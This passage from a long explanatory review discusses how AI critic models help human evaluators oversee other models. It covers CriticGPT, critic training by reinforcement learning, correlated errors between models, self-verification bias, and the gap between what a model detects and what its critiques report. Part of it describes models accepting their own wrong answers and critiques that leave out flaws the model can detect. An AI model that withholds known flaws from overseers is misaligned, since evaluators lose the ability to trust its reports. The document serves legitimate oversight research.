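Another explanation for the weaker result, given in an appendix, is that CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs. A critic trained on the mistakes that contractors think of will look for those mistakes, but a language model may make others. The planted bugs were also more severe on average than the natural ones and harder for people to catch.

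Work on older bug detectors shows how poorly training on planted errors can carry over to real ones. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained a small model on code with randomly planted errors, such as the wrong variable name. It was nearly perfect on other planted errors, but on real bugs from public code, recall dropped by 56 percent and precision by 7 percent. When they added sound code in realistic proportions, precision was only 3 percent, because real bugs are so rare that false alarms far outnumbered correct detections. CriticGPT's contractors planted far more varied and realistic bugs, and its skill carried over much better. The problem of proportions still applies to any critic that trains mostly on faulty answers and then reviews mostly sound ones.

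McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant the bugs, in the hope that these would look more like a model's own errors. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that they would. The researchers told a coding agent to plant bugs in existing software, and separately told it to add new features, keeping the cases where it broke something by accident. The deliberate bugs fell mostly into a few types and involved 1.3 files on average. The accidental ones had a mix of types closer to that of real software, and the changes that caused them involved 4.2 files on average. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 55 percent of the deliberate bugs and 41 percent of the accidental ones. The study measured repair rather than criticism, but its results suggest that a critic should be trained on bugs that a model introduces by accident.

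*ExecuCritic* (2026) takes this approach. Its critic trains on the author model's current errors, and hidden tests determine whether each program works. This removes the mismatch between planted and natural errors, but it requires tests, which can't be run on prose such as a history of the Suez Canal.

### Errors in answers rated "flawless"

The natural bugs in the main experiment are also limited, because a person had already found every one of them. Developers most need help with natural errors that people miss, and neither set of bugs contains those.

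In another test, McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT (without search) review a large number of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people looked at the answer again with the critique beside them. In 24 percent of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6 percent received a similarly poor rating.

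The 24 percent is a share of only the answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6 percent is a share of all the answers that contractors rated again. If CriticGPT had flagged one answer in four, 24 percent of the flagged answers would also have been 6 percent of all answers. The people who reviewed the flagged answers had also just read an argument that the answer was bad, and some may have accepted it too readily.

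The test shows that CriticGPT found hundreds of errors that a paid evaluator had missed, and that training on code transferred to other subjects. A second look turned up a serious problem in 6 percent of randomly chosen answers and 24 percent of flagged ones, so evaluators can save time by starting with the flagged answers. The researchers could raise that rate further by starting with the critiques that their reward model scored highest.

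### From short snippets to whole projects

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code. The tampered answers averaged about 400 tokens (words or parts of words), and 95 percent were under about 660. The critic could not look at other files, and each planted bug was in one place that a comment could point to. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

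The reviewer that OpenAI deployed had both special training and tools. Human evaluators compared its comments with GPT-5's on recent changes to popular open-source projects and found that they were less likely to be wrong or unimportant. GPT-5 had already found many high-impact problems when given only the changed lines, but it had also reported many false ones. Critique training may therefore help a strong general model more by removing bad comments than by finding additional bugs.

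Training also seems to help with longer tasks when the critic advises another model. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained small critics to interrupt a larger coding agent every five or ten steps, point out errors, suggest a strategy and warn when its budget was running low. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the critics raised the success rates of six agents by 5.6 to 16.0 percent. The training critiques came from Claude Opus 4.6, so the small critics may have been passing on some of a stronger model's judgement. No person read the advice, and advising an agent on what to do next differs from identifying what is wrong.

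### Rewarding a critic for the answer it leads to

Training CriticGPT took several months of contractors' work. Other researchers have removed the human rater by giving the critique to the author model and checking whether its next answer is better. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards the critic when the revised program passes a set of tests. Both models started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open programming model, so the study can compare a trained critic directly with self-critique. The table gives results on difficult competition problems after one revision, as percentages of all problems.

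| Critic | Solved after revision | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Same model, untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Same model, trained by imitation | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Same model, with reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| Same model, untrained but shown test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |

Plain self-critique broke almost as many programs as it fixed. Training the critic by imitation made it more active but didn't improve the result, and only reinforcement learning produced a clear gain. But the untrained model did equally well once it could see which tests had failed. Where such evidence is available, giving it to the author model may help as much as training a critic.

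The trained critic's advantage was less consistent when GPT-4o wrote the solutions. On the same competition problems, the trained critic raised GPT-4o's success rate to 23.0 percent, compared with 21.0 percent with GPT-4o's own critiques. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, GPT-4o did better with its own critiques (34.8 percent) than with the trained critic's (33.4 percent), and best with the untrained Qwen model's (35.4 percent).

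Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found a weakness in this kind of reward. They worked mainly on mathematics and kept the author model fixed while the critic trained. When they rewarded the critic only for a correct revised answer, it became too cautious, preserving right answers but correcting few wrong ones. When they gave a much larger reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one, the critic suggested changes too readily and spoiled more right answers. In both cases the critic had not properly learned to tell right answers from wrong ones.

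They therefore split the training in two. In stage one the critic earns a reward of 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 if not, whatever the author does next. In stage two it also earns a reward for the revised answer:

$$R = r_{\text{revised}} + \beta\, r_{\text{verdict}}$$

Here $r_{\text{revised}}$ is 1 if the new answer is correct, $r_{\text{verdict}}$ is the stage-one reward, and $\beta$ sets how much the verdict counts. A penalty also keeps the critic close to what it learned in stage one. With a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, the full method reached 48.6 percent accuracy after revision. Accuracy was 47.6 percent without stage one and 45.9 percent without stage two.

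CriticGPT was rewarded for satisfying a person who knew about one real bug and wanted a clear account of it. Critique-RL rewards its critic for getting the verdict right and prompting a better answer, whether or not anyone understands why. For the canal history, the comment "wrong, use 1869" would earn the full reward, though it gives an evaluator no reason to believe it. A comment with a false reason might also earn it if it happened to make the author reconsider the date. *RefCritic* (2025) reports that critics trained by imitation often reached correct verdicts through flawed reasoning, and neither half of Critique-RL's reward penalises this directly. CriticGPT's reward has the opposite weakness, since a rater may be impressed by a false claim about code other than the planted bug.

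For a related reason, Trębacz and colleagues train code review for people as a separate task. The automatic checks they use in training a code-writing model should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise false alarms, but a reviewer that writes for people has to avoid false alarms and cope with unclear intentions.

### A separate critic or a better-trained author

In the main experiments of McAleese, Xie and Xi, the trained critic started from the same base model as the untrained critic it was compared with. The gains are therefore evidence that training in criticism helps, but they can't show any benefit from separate weights. They are also compatible with self-critique, because a developer could give the same training to the model that wrote the work and have it review its own output.

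Xi and colleagues made that comparison on MATH with a 7-billion-parameter model. One baseline was SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct its own answers.

| Method | Final accuracy | Correct verdicts on the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Author model alone | 45.7% | – |
| Author trained further to solve problems | 49.8% | – |
| Author trained to correct itself (SCoRe) | 56.5% | 72.5% |
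| Fixed author with a critic trained by imitation | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Fixed author with the Critique-RL critic | 58.4% | 85.2% |

Final accuracy was only 1.9 points higher with the separate critic than with the model that corrected its own answers, and that model did better than the critic trained by imitation. The training method mattered more than whether there was one network or two. The gap in how accurately they judged answers was much larger, and it probably matters more to a human evaluator, who first needs to know whether to trust the answer. But the results cover only one set of problems and one model size, and a program did all the scoring.

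A separate critic can also work with author models it never trained with. Xi and colleagues paired their 7-billion-parameter critic with a 72-billion-parameter author model. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 79.1 to 80.3 percent, and the critic's verdicts were right 89 percent of the time. The small gain suggests that a strong author model benefits less from a weaker critic's feedback, even when most of the critic's verdicts are right.

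Newer designs fall between self-critique and a fully separate critic model. *ExecuCritic* keeps one shared base model frozen and trains two small sets of additional weights, one for writing code and one for criticising it. OpenAI's deployed reviewer goes further, sharing its underlying model with the code writer. Both designs gain the benefit of critique training without a second large model to maintain, but the critic retains any falsehoods the shared base model learned in pre-training.

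## The case for a critic built on a different model

Self-critique and training in criticism are both unlikely to correct a factual error that the author model learned in training, such as dating the opening of the Suez Canal to 1867. Supporters of outside critics argue from such cases that a critic cannot help with errors it shares with the author model, and that models with different origins should share fewer errors. The strength of this argument depends on how much the models' mistakes differ and how much ability a developer gives up by using a critic other than its best model. Nearly all the evidence comes from verifiers, which accept or reject answers, rather than from critiques that people read.

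### How many errors two models share

Suppose that the author gets a share $p$ of some set of questions wrong, and that the critic, answering alone, gets a share $q$ wrong. Let $A$ equal 1 when the author is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let $C$ do the same for the critic. The chance that both are wrong is the average of $A$ times $C$, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance:

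$$P(\text{both wrong}) = E[AC] = pq + \mathrm{Cov}(A, C)$$

The covariance is the correlation of the two models' errors, $\phi$, multiplied by the two standard deviations. A variable that equals 1 with probability $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = pq + \phi\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

If each model gets 20 percent of the questions wrong, $pq$ is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. With uncorrelated errors, both models are wrong on 4 percent of the questions, so the critic shares a fifth of the author's errors. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 12 percent, and the critic shares 60 percent of the author's errors. The higher correlation halves the share of errors the critic could catch, from 80 to 40 percent.

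The formula is a simplification, because a critic can sometimes find a flaw in an argument it could not have written itself, and two models can be wrong in different ways. A critic that had wrongly learned that the canal opened in 1871 would still object to 1867, and an evaluator who looked up the date would find 1869. The evaluator is worst off when both models have learned the same wrong date, because the critic then has no basis for objecting.

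### How alike different models' mistakes are

*Hidden Clones* compared vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

Across 136 pairs of models, *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.67 for models from the same family and 0.53 for models from different families. If these figures held for an author model and a critic that each got 20 percent of questions wrong, a critic from the same family would share 74 percent of the author model's errors, and a critic from another family would share 62 percent. Changing family would therefore raise the share of errors the critic could catch from 26 to 38 percent. That is a real improvement, but the critic would still be unable to catch most of the errors.

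Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using two public collections of multiple-choice results. In the first, which covered 71 models, the rate was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random choice. In the second, which covered 349 models and had ten options for most questions, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. These rates differ from $\phi$, which counts two wrong answers as a shared error even when the answers are different.

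Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, but accuracy could matter more than origin. In the smaller collection, sharing a company raised the rate of agreement by 2.2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, since accurate models will also agree with each other when the key is wrong.

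A measure that corrects for accuracy gives a similar picture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, defined the similarity of two models as

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. A score of 0 means the models are no more alike than unrelated ones. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

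The researchers also tested whether models favour similar models when judging answers. Without an answer key, nine models marked written answers to 8,707 difficult questions. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the relationship remained after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 percent to 41).

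A developer who wants an outside critic therefore faces a trade-off, because a more capable critic is likely to make mistakes more like those of a capable author. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. If the trend has continued, today's strongest models share more mistakes than these did.

### What a verifier from another family adds

The largest direct comparison is by Lu and colleagues, who tested 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Their main comparison used 21 of these models, all post-trained. Each model solved problems, then judged solutions from itself, other models in its family and models in other families.

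To compare verifiers, they defined verifier gain as the verifier's precision minus the author's accuracy. Precision here means the share of accepted solutions, not of reported flaws, that are right. If $a$ is the author's accuracy, $T$ the share of right solutions that the verifier accepts and $F$ its false acceptance rate, then

$$\text{verifier gain} = \frac{aT}{aT + (1-a)F} - a$$

Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right, and a verifier accepts 54 of those and 10 of the 40 wrong ones. Its precision is 54 out of 64, or 84 percent, so the verifier gain is 24 percentage points. Verifier gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if a program kept asking the model that wrote the solutions for new ones until the verifier accepted one. Lu and colleagues ran that procedure with 144 pairs of models and found that verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well, especially when they allowed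 up to ten attempts.

Gains from verification were smallest when models checked their own solutions, slightly larger when they checked those of another model in the same family, and largest when they checked those of a different family. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking themselves. They accepted more of the wrong solutions that came from themselves or models in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. The more an outside verifier's own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, the more wrong solutions it accepted and the smaller the gain.

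Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after training to reason at length. They found that the training made the models much better at solving problems and at verifying solutions from other model families. But it also made the models accept a larger share of their own incorrect solutions, and it reduced the gain from self-verification.

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work as they write it, so another check adds little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 or 2 percent of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If this explanation is right, a reasoning model has already corrected many of the errors it could detect, and most of the errors that reach the evaluator are ones it can't detect. That would weaken the case for self-critique even if models had no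 bias toward their own work.

The comparison probably overstates the advantage of outside verifiers in one respect. When a strong model checks its own work, the errors are few and hard to see. When it checks other families, many of those models are weaker and make more errors, which are easier to catch. The comparison may also understate the benefit of a truly different origin, because some pairs that count as cross-family have closely related base models. The study's four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on its own model's reasoning.

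### Models judging their own mistakes

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, separated these effects by having each of six small open vision-language models judge the same wrong answers to questions from five medical-image collections. When the models judged their own answers in fresh contexts, they accepted 71.0 percent of the wrong ones on average. About half of their verdicts on all answers, right and wrong, were mistaken.

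The researchers then gave all six models the 20,394 wrong answers that the group had produced, without revealing which model had written each one. Their statistical analysis accounted for some models accepting almost anything and for some models' errors being easier to accept than others'. Even so, all six models were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios ranging from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma.

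The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a model would accept a particular wrong answer half the time if another model had written it, so the odds are 1. An odds ratio of 2.32 would raise the probability of acceptance to 70 percent (2.32/3.32), and a ratio of 8.53 would raise it to 90 percent.

The average effect is smaller than this example suggests, because a model will accept or reject many wrong answers whichever model wrote them. In a second experiment, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models accepted their own wrong answers 6 to 36 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. The difference for MedGemma was 13 points. The models also favoured their own right answers, by 5 to 14 points.

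The sessions were new and the authorship was hidden, so neither the earlier conversation nor a label can explain this preference. Jin and colleagues leave the cause open but mention shared blind spots and writing style as possible causes. One of their tests points towards blind spots. They took 1,503 questions that the models had got wrong and had the models answer again without seeing their earlier answers. Only 8 percent of the new answers were right, and about three-quarters repeated the original error or were compatible with it. In the terms of the formula, the models' second attempts shared 92 percent of the errors in their first.

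These results support using an outside verifier, but they don't suggest that one would be reliable. On average, models' acceptance rate was about 18 points higher for their own wrong answers than for other models' wrong answers. If the same gap held in the main experiment, the models would still accept roughly half of each other's wrong answers. In a comparison of five models, false acceptance was also 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones.

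### Getting a different view from the same model

Jin and colleagues also tried to correct the problem without bringing in another model. Their method, MirageCheck, reviews only answers that the model has already accepted. Suppose that the model says an X-ray shows fluid around the left lung, and accepts this answer when asked to check it. MirageCheck then works as follows:

1. In a new session, the model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer. This time it says that the fluid is around the right lung.
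2. In the step called Contrast, the model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question that would decide between them, such as "On which side is the fluid?"
3. In Measure, a new session shows the model the image and this question, but neither answer. The model records what it sees.
4. In Bind, the model sees the recorded observation and the two answers, in random order and without labels. It chooses the answer that the observation supports.

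The original answer remains accepted only if the model chooses it. The rival answer determines what to look for, but doesn't itself count against the original.

Across all models and collections, MirageCheck accepted 39.5 percent of wrong answers, while the best of the other same-model methods accepted 58.9 percent. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, was 61.2 percent for MirageCheck and 57.8 percent for that method. Guessing would score 50 percent, so neither is a good verifier. MirageCheck also rejected more right answers. On one collection, it cut false acceptance from 72 to 40 percent but raised false rejection from 15 to 31 percent.

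MirageCheck needs about nine calls to the model for each answer. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement, because a majority vote over nine ordinary checks accepted far more wrong answers. A developer may therefore be able to get part of the advantage of an outside critic from the author model, by hiding the answer and asking a narrower question than "is this right?" The study did not compare MirageCheck with a check by another model, and nobody read the recorded observations. They could still help an evaluator, who can check a claim such as "the fluid is on the right" against the image.

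Asking the author model to critique its own text in a new session is less promising when the error is a canal's opening date, because the model would probably give the same wrong year again.

### Errors of fact

Lu and colleagues found that verification helped most with school and competition mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles. It helped less with questions that depend on knowledge, including common-sense, specialist science and social science questions. An outside critic may therefore be less useful for catching a wrong historical date than it first appears, because confirming the date takes much the same knowledge as supplying it.

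Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, studied when a second model has that knowledge. They didn't ask the second model for a verdict. They had it read the first model's answer and measured how improbable it found the words. For an answer of $T$ tokens, to which the second model assigns probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, the measure is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

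In one example, Llama-3-8B generates the claim that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B assigns a low probability to that year, which produces a high score, indicating a likely error. Llama-3-8B's own uncertainty can't reveal a mistake like this if it assigns a high probability to the wrong date.

The measure for each signal was the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the second model's surprise scored 0.73 on average, and the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. The second model did not have to be much better than the first. The best pair was two models of similar size from different families, and across all pairs the gap in accuracy between the two models made no clear difference.

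The results were different for TriviaQA, where a model has to produce the answer itself. Pairs with a large gap in accuracy scored 0.78, and pairs with a small gap scored 0.59. When the models answered without a supporting text, the first model's uncertainty was a slightly better signal than the second model's surprise. Gorbett and Jana suggest that a model of similar size may lack the same knowledge, even if it comes from a different family. They did not test second models that were less accurate than the first.

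The date in the canal history resembles a TriviaQA question more than a multiple-choice one, since the author had to supply it. A critic built on a different model may therefore still miss the error unless it also knows more about the subject than the author does or can look the date up.

### When the outside critic is weaker

An outside critic can be much less capable than the best available model. Two averages that Pandit and colleagues published for each verifier of mathematical proofs imply that GPT-5 caught at least 79 percent of wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 about 44 percent and GPT-4.1 about 14 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 had particular trouble with errors by the two stronger models. A developer who used Claude Sonnet 4 instead of GPT-5 to check GPT-5's proofs would have a critic built on a different model, but would probably catch fewer errors.

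The formula for shared errors shows roughly how much weaker an outside critic can be before self-critique becomes the better choice. Suppose the author gets 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. Each critic answers the questions itself and objects whenever its answer differs from the author's. The self-critic, working in a new session, also gets 20 wrong, including 16 that the author got wrong. The table compares it with two outside critics. All the numbers are invented, but the outside critics' correlations are close to the one in *Hidden Clones* for models from different families.

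| Critic | Questions it gets wrong | Correlation with author's errors | Errors caught, of 20 | Right answers it objects to, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critic | 20 | 0.75 | 4 | 4 |
| Outside critic, slightly weaker | 25 | 0.52 | 6 | 11 |
| Outside critic, much weaker | 31 | 0.53 | 4 | 15 |

The much weaker critic catches as many of the author's errors as the self-critic does, even though it gets 50% more questions wrong than the author. But it raises 15 false alarms, compared with the self-critic's 4, so an evaluator would be worse off with it.

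The slightly weaker critic catches two more errors than the self-critic but raises seven more false alarms. It is the better choice only if catching one more error outweighs checking three and a half more false alarms. That could easily be true when the false alarms are about dates, which take a minute to look up, but not when they are comments on code that take an hour to investigate.

The result depends heavily on how often the self-critic repeats its own earlier errors. If it repeated 92 percent of them, as the medical models did, it would catch fewer than two of the 20, and even a much weaker outside critic would find more. The example also assumes that a critic has to answer each question itself. Where checking is easier than answering, every critic should do better than it does in the table.

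### Written critiques from weaker models

A weak critic may contribute more than its verdicts suggest. A verifier has to decide whether the whole answer is right, but a critique can help by pointing to something worth another look. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* by having a large model answer a question, a smaller one write a critique, and the large model revise its answer.

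The revised answers were better on all three kinds of task. On competition mathematics, the large model's accuracy rose from 71.7 to 75.0 percent, a gain of two problems out of 60, although the critic could solve only 40 percent of the problems itself. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 50.5 to 52.0 percent. The largest gain was on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, where accuracy rose from 61.6 to 72.1 percent.

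But the experiment did not test the large model revising its answer without a critique, or after criticising itself, so some of the improvement may come from having a second try. One result suggests this was true on IFEval. Where they could, the researchers deliberately reused a critique that had led the model to spoil a right answer. Even with these harmful critiques, the model succeeded at least once in sixteen attempts on 88 percent of the tasks, compared with 78 percent when it did not revise. On GPQA Diamond, the quality of the critique mattered more. Ordinary weak critiques raised the equivalent score from 84 to 90 percent, but with harmful ones it was 83 percent.

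Each critic also came from the same family as the model it criticised. The study therefore shows that a weaker critic can be useful, but it does not test whether a different origin helps. Goel and colleagues provide some evidence on origin from a related method, which trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Across 12 pairs, the strong model improved more on tasks where the two models differed more. This suggests that a weak model can pass on knowledge the strong one lacks, at least through labels.

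Xie and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o come closer to testing written critiques from a weaker outside model. On LiveCodeBench, critiques from an untrained Qwen model helped GPT-4o about as much as its own did, which suggests that a weaker model from another family can sometimes match self-critique. In both this experiment and the one on weak critics, the model that read the critique had also written the answer, and it could ignore bad advice if it could solve the problem anyway. A human evaluator who doesn't know the answer is less able to ignore bad advice.

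## Whether a model reports the flaws it can detect

A model may detect that an answer is flawed and still write a critique that doesn't tell the evaluator what is wrong. The model may be unable to put the flaw into words, or it may not have learned to report it, and the remedy depends on which is the cause. Saunders and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much a model leaves out. They compared how accurately a model's better answers can be identified from its own verdicts and by people using its critiques. On summaries, the verdicts worked better, and the difference did not shrink in larger models.

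### Three abilities on one scale

An answer, a verdict and a critique are different kinds of output, so nobody can compare their quality directly. Saunders and colleagues instead measured how good the final answer is when a developer relies on each ability:

- G, for generation, is the average quality of the model's answers.
- D, for discrimination, is the quality of the best of N answers according to the model's own flaw score. The flaw score is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether an answer has flaws, and the developer keeps the answer with the lowest score.
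- C, for critique, is the quality of the best of N answers according to a person who reads the model's critique of each. The person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the developer keeps the answer with the least severe valid criticism.

All N answers respond to the same question, because otherwise a model could do well at discrimination just by recognising which questions are hard. The main results use N = 2.

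The three gaps are differences between these quantities:

$$\text{GD} = D - G \qquad \text{GC} = C - G \qquad \text{CD} = D - C$$

Suppose that 60 percent of a model's answers are good. If it writes two answers, both are good 36 percent of the time and both are bad 16 percent of the time. In the other 48 percent, one is good and one is bad, and the choice matters only in these mixed pairs. Suppose also that the flaw score picks the good answer in 80 percent of mixed pairs, while a person reading the critiques picks it in 65 percent.

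| Ability | Calculation | Good answers |
|---|---|---|
| G | – | 60.0% |
| D | 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.80 | 74.4% |
| C | 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.65 | 67.2% |

The GD gap is 14.4 points, and the GC and CD gaps are 7.2 points each. In general, if a share $p$ of answers is good and a method picks the good answer in a share $s$ of mixed pairs, it improves on G by

$$2p(1-p)\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

### What each gap means for an evaluator

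A positive GD gap means that the model can tell some of its bad answers from its good ones. This ability lets a program choose better answers, but doesn't help the evaluator find a particular flaw. A positive GC gap means that the critiques contain information people can use.

If the GC gap were negative, people relying on the model's critiques would tend to prefer its worse answers, and training on their judgements would reinforce those answers.

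The CD gap matters most for choosing a critic. When it is positive, the model's verdicts contain information that is missing from its critiques. In the worked example, a person who has to rely on the model's explanations gets only half of the improvement available from its verdicts. Saunders and colleagues consider a CD gap of zero an ambitious goal, because a model that could explain what is wrong with every poor answer would let people notice misleading answers.

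They also expect the gap to depend on the task. For example, people can easily tell cats from dogs in photographs but find it hard to explain why a particular cat is not a dog.

However, a critic may be able to point out flaws that a model trained to give verdicts would miss. For example, if no programmer has yet noticed a common security weakness, a model trained on programmers' labels will learn to pass code containing it, as they did. A critic might still point out the weakness if it can predict that a programmer would recognise the problem once shown it.

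### What Saunders and colleagues found

The GD and GC gaps were positive except where a model could not do the task at all. The CD gap was positive on some tasks and negative on others. The judgements came from people for summaries and from a program for the artificial tasks.

| Task | What a critique has to name | CD gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Any flaw that a person accepts | Positive |
| Logic formulas (3-SAT) | A clause that the answer fails to satisfy | Positive |
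| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Reading comprehension (RACE) | A wrongly answered question and the right answer | Negative |
| Sorting words alphabetically | A missing or extra word, or two words in the wrong order | Negative |

On summaries, the CD gap stayed about the same across model sizes. It may have fallen as models grew on most of the artificial tasks, but it rose on RACE. The researchers conclude that the gaps are specific to each task, and that it is unclear whether developers can close the CD gap in general.

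Even with a constant CD gap, larger models may have become somewhat better at explaining the flaws they detect. The best models wrote flawless summaries more than twice as often as the weakest, which makes mixed pairs more common. By the formula above, 25.5 percent of pairs are mixed when $p$ is 0.15 and 42 percent when it is 0.30. If the CD gap stayed at 5 points (an invented figure), the flaw score's lead over critiques in mixed pairs would have fallen from 20 points to 12. This arithmetic applies only to the share of flawless answers, and the researchers also measured quality in other ways.

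### Why the gap can be negative

Critiques can sometimes do better than verdicts from the same model, probably because the method has a person or program check the critiques. A model can guess at a flaw with little confidence, and the checker will throw out the guess if it is wrong, whereas nobody corrects the flaw score this way.

The artificial tasks show how much this can matter. In one addition problem, the model gives 505,579 + 900,050 as 1,505,629, and a valid critique says that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. If the answer is right, no critique of it can be valid. So in a mixed pair, the good answer wins whenever the critique of the bad one is valid. If that critique is invalid too, the pair is tied, and a coin toss picks the good answer half the time. If the critique of a bad answer is valid with probability $r$, then

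$$s_C = r + \frac{1-r}{2} = \frac{1+r}{2}$$

A critic that names the real error only 30 percent of the time would still pick the right answer in 65 percent of mixed pairs. The published RACE example has two questions with four options each. If one answer is wrong, a random guess at the critique is valid one time in six. Guessing critiques this way would pick the right answer 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing the verdict directly.

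Saunders and colleagues suspect that this advantage explains the negative gaps, but they did not test this. They expect the advantage to be small for large models and realistic tasks, and they regard it as a real benefit of having a person check the critiques. Critiques of summaries had the same advantage and still did worse than verdicts, so the true gap for summaries is probably larger than the measured one.

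### Why verdicts did better on summaries

Some flaws are hard to put into words. For example, a summary may give a slightly wrong impression through its emphasis even though every sentence is true. A model trained on thousands of human verdicts could recognise the general pattern without being able to describe where the problem lies.

A model may also fail to report a flaw that it is able to describe. In the 2022 experiment, such omissions may have come from the model copying the habits of the contractors it was trained to imitate. If contractors often complained about missing details, the model would tend to do the same, even when an answer had a worse fault. The omissions could not have been a strategy for protecting its reward, because the model had learned only by imitation.

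The flaw score might also reflect writing style rather than flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model could identify a contractor by their style and guess that this contractor's summaries tend to attract criticism. The model would then give a correct verdict without detecting any particular error, so it would have none to report in a critique. The answers in the main measurement came from the model, which imitates many contractors, so this cue would have to persist in its imitations. The artificial tasks offer no such cue, yet one of them, logic formulas, also had a positive gap, so style can't be the whole explanation.

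Giving the model more attempts helped, which suggests that it could produce some of the missing information. In one variant, it wrote eight critiques of each answer, and a person judged the one with the highest helpfulness score, the model's own estimate of whether a critique is valid and useful. In another, a person read all eight and used the most severe. Both variants did better than a single critique. Reading all eight did best, but still seemed to do worse than the flaw score.

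Critiques were also less reliable for choosing among many answers. Picking the best of four did better than picking the best of two, but the best of eight may have done worse than the best of four, though the measurements were noisy. A larger set is more likely to contain a bad answer whose flaw the critic misses, which could explain a decline.

Another test used the pairs of honest and deliberately misleading summaries from the assistance experiment. The researchers tried to identify the honest summary using either the flaw score or the helpfulness score of the best critique. Sampling more critiques improved the results from the helpfulness score, but they appeared to level off below those from the flaw score. No person judged the critiques in this test. Nitpicks may also have received high helpfulness scores, because the researchers had trained the score to predict whether a critique was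 helpful rather than how severe the flaw was.

### Signals inside the model

Newer studies have looked for information in a model that is missing even from its verdicts. They use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the model's internal activations. None of these studies involves critiques written for people.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or made a product. They had each model produce 1,000 answers to each question and then paired the correct answers with the incorrect ones. For a method $S$ that scores answers, they defined knowledge of a question as the share of pairs it ranks correctly:

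$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which } S(\text{correct}) > S(\text{incorrect})}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The external methods scored an answer by the probability of the model generating it, or of the model outputting "true" when asked whether it was right. The internal method was a probe. On average, $K$ was 40 percent higher for the probe than for the external methods, with gains from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. On 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

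This suggests that the CD gap may understate how much a model fails to report, because D depends on the model's verdict. But a developer can't assume that a better prompt would get the model to report the information, because the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions and may detect patterns that the model doesn't use when it writes.

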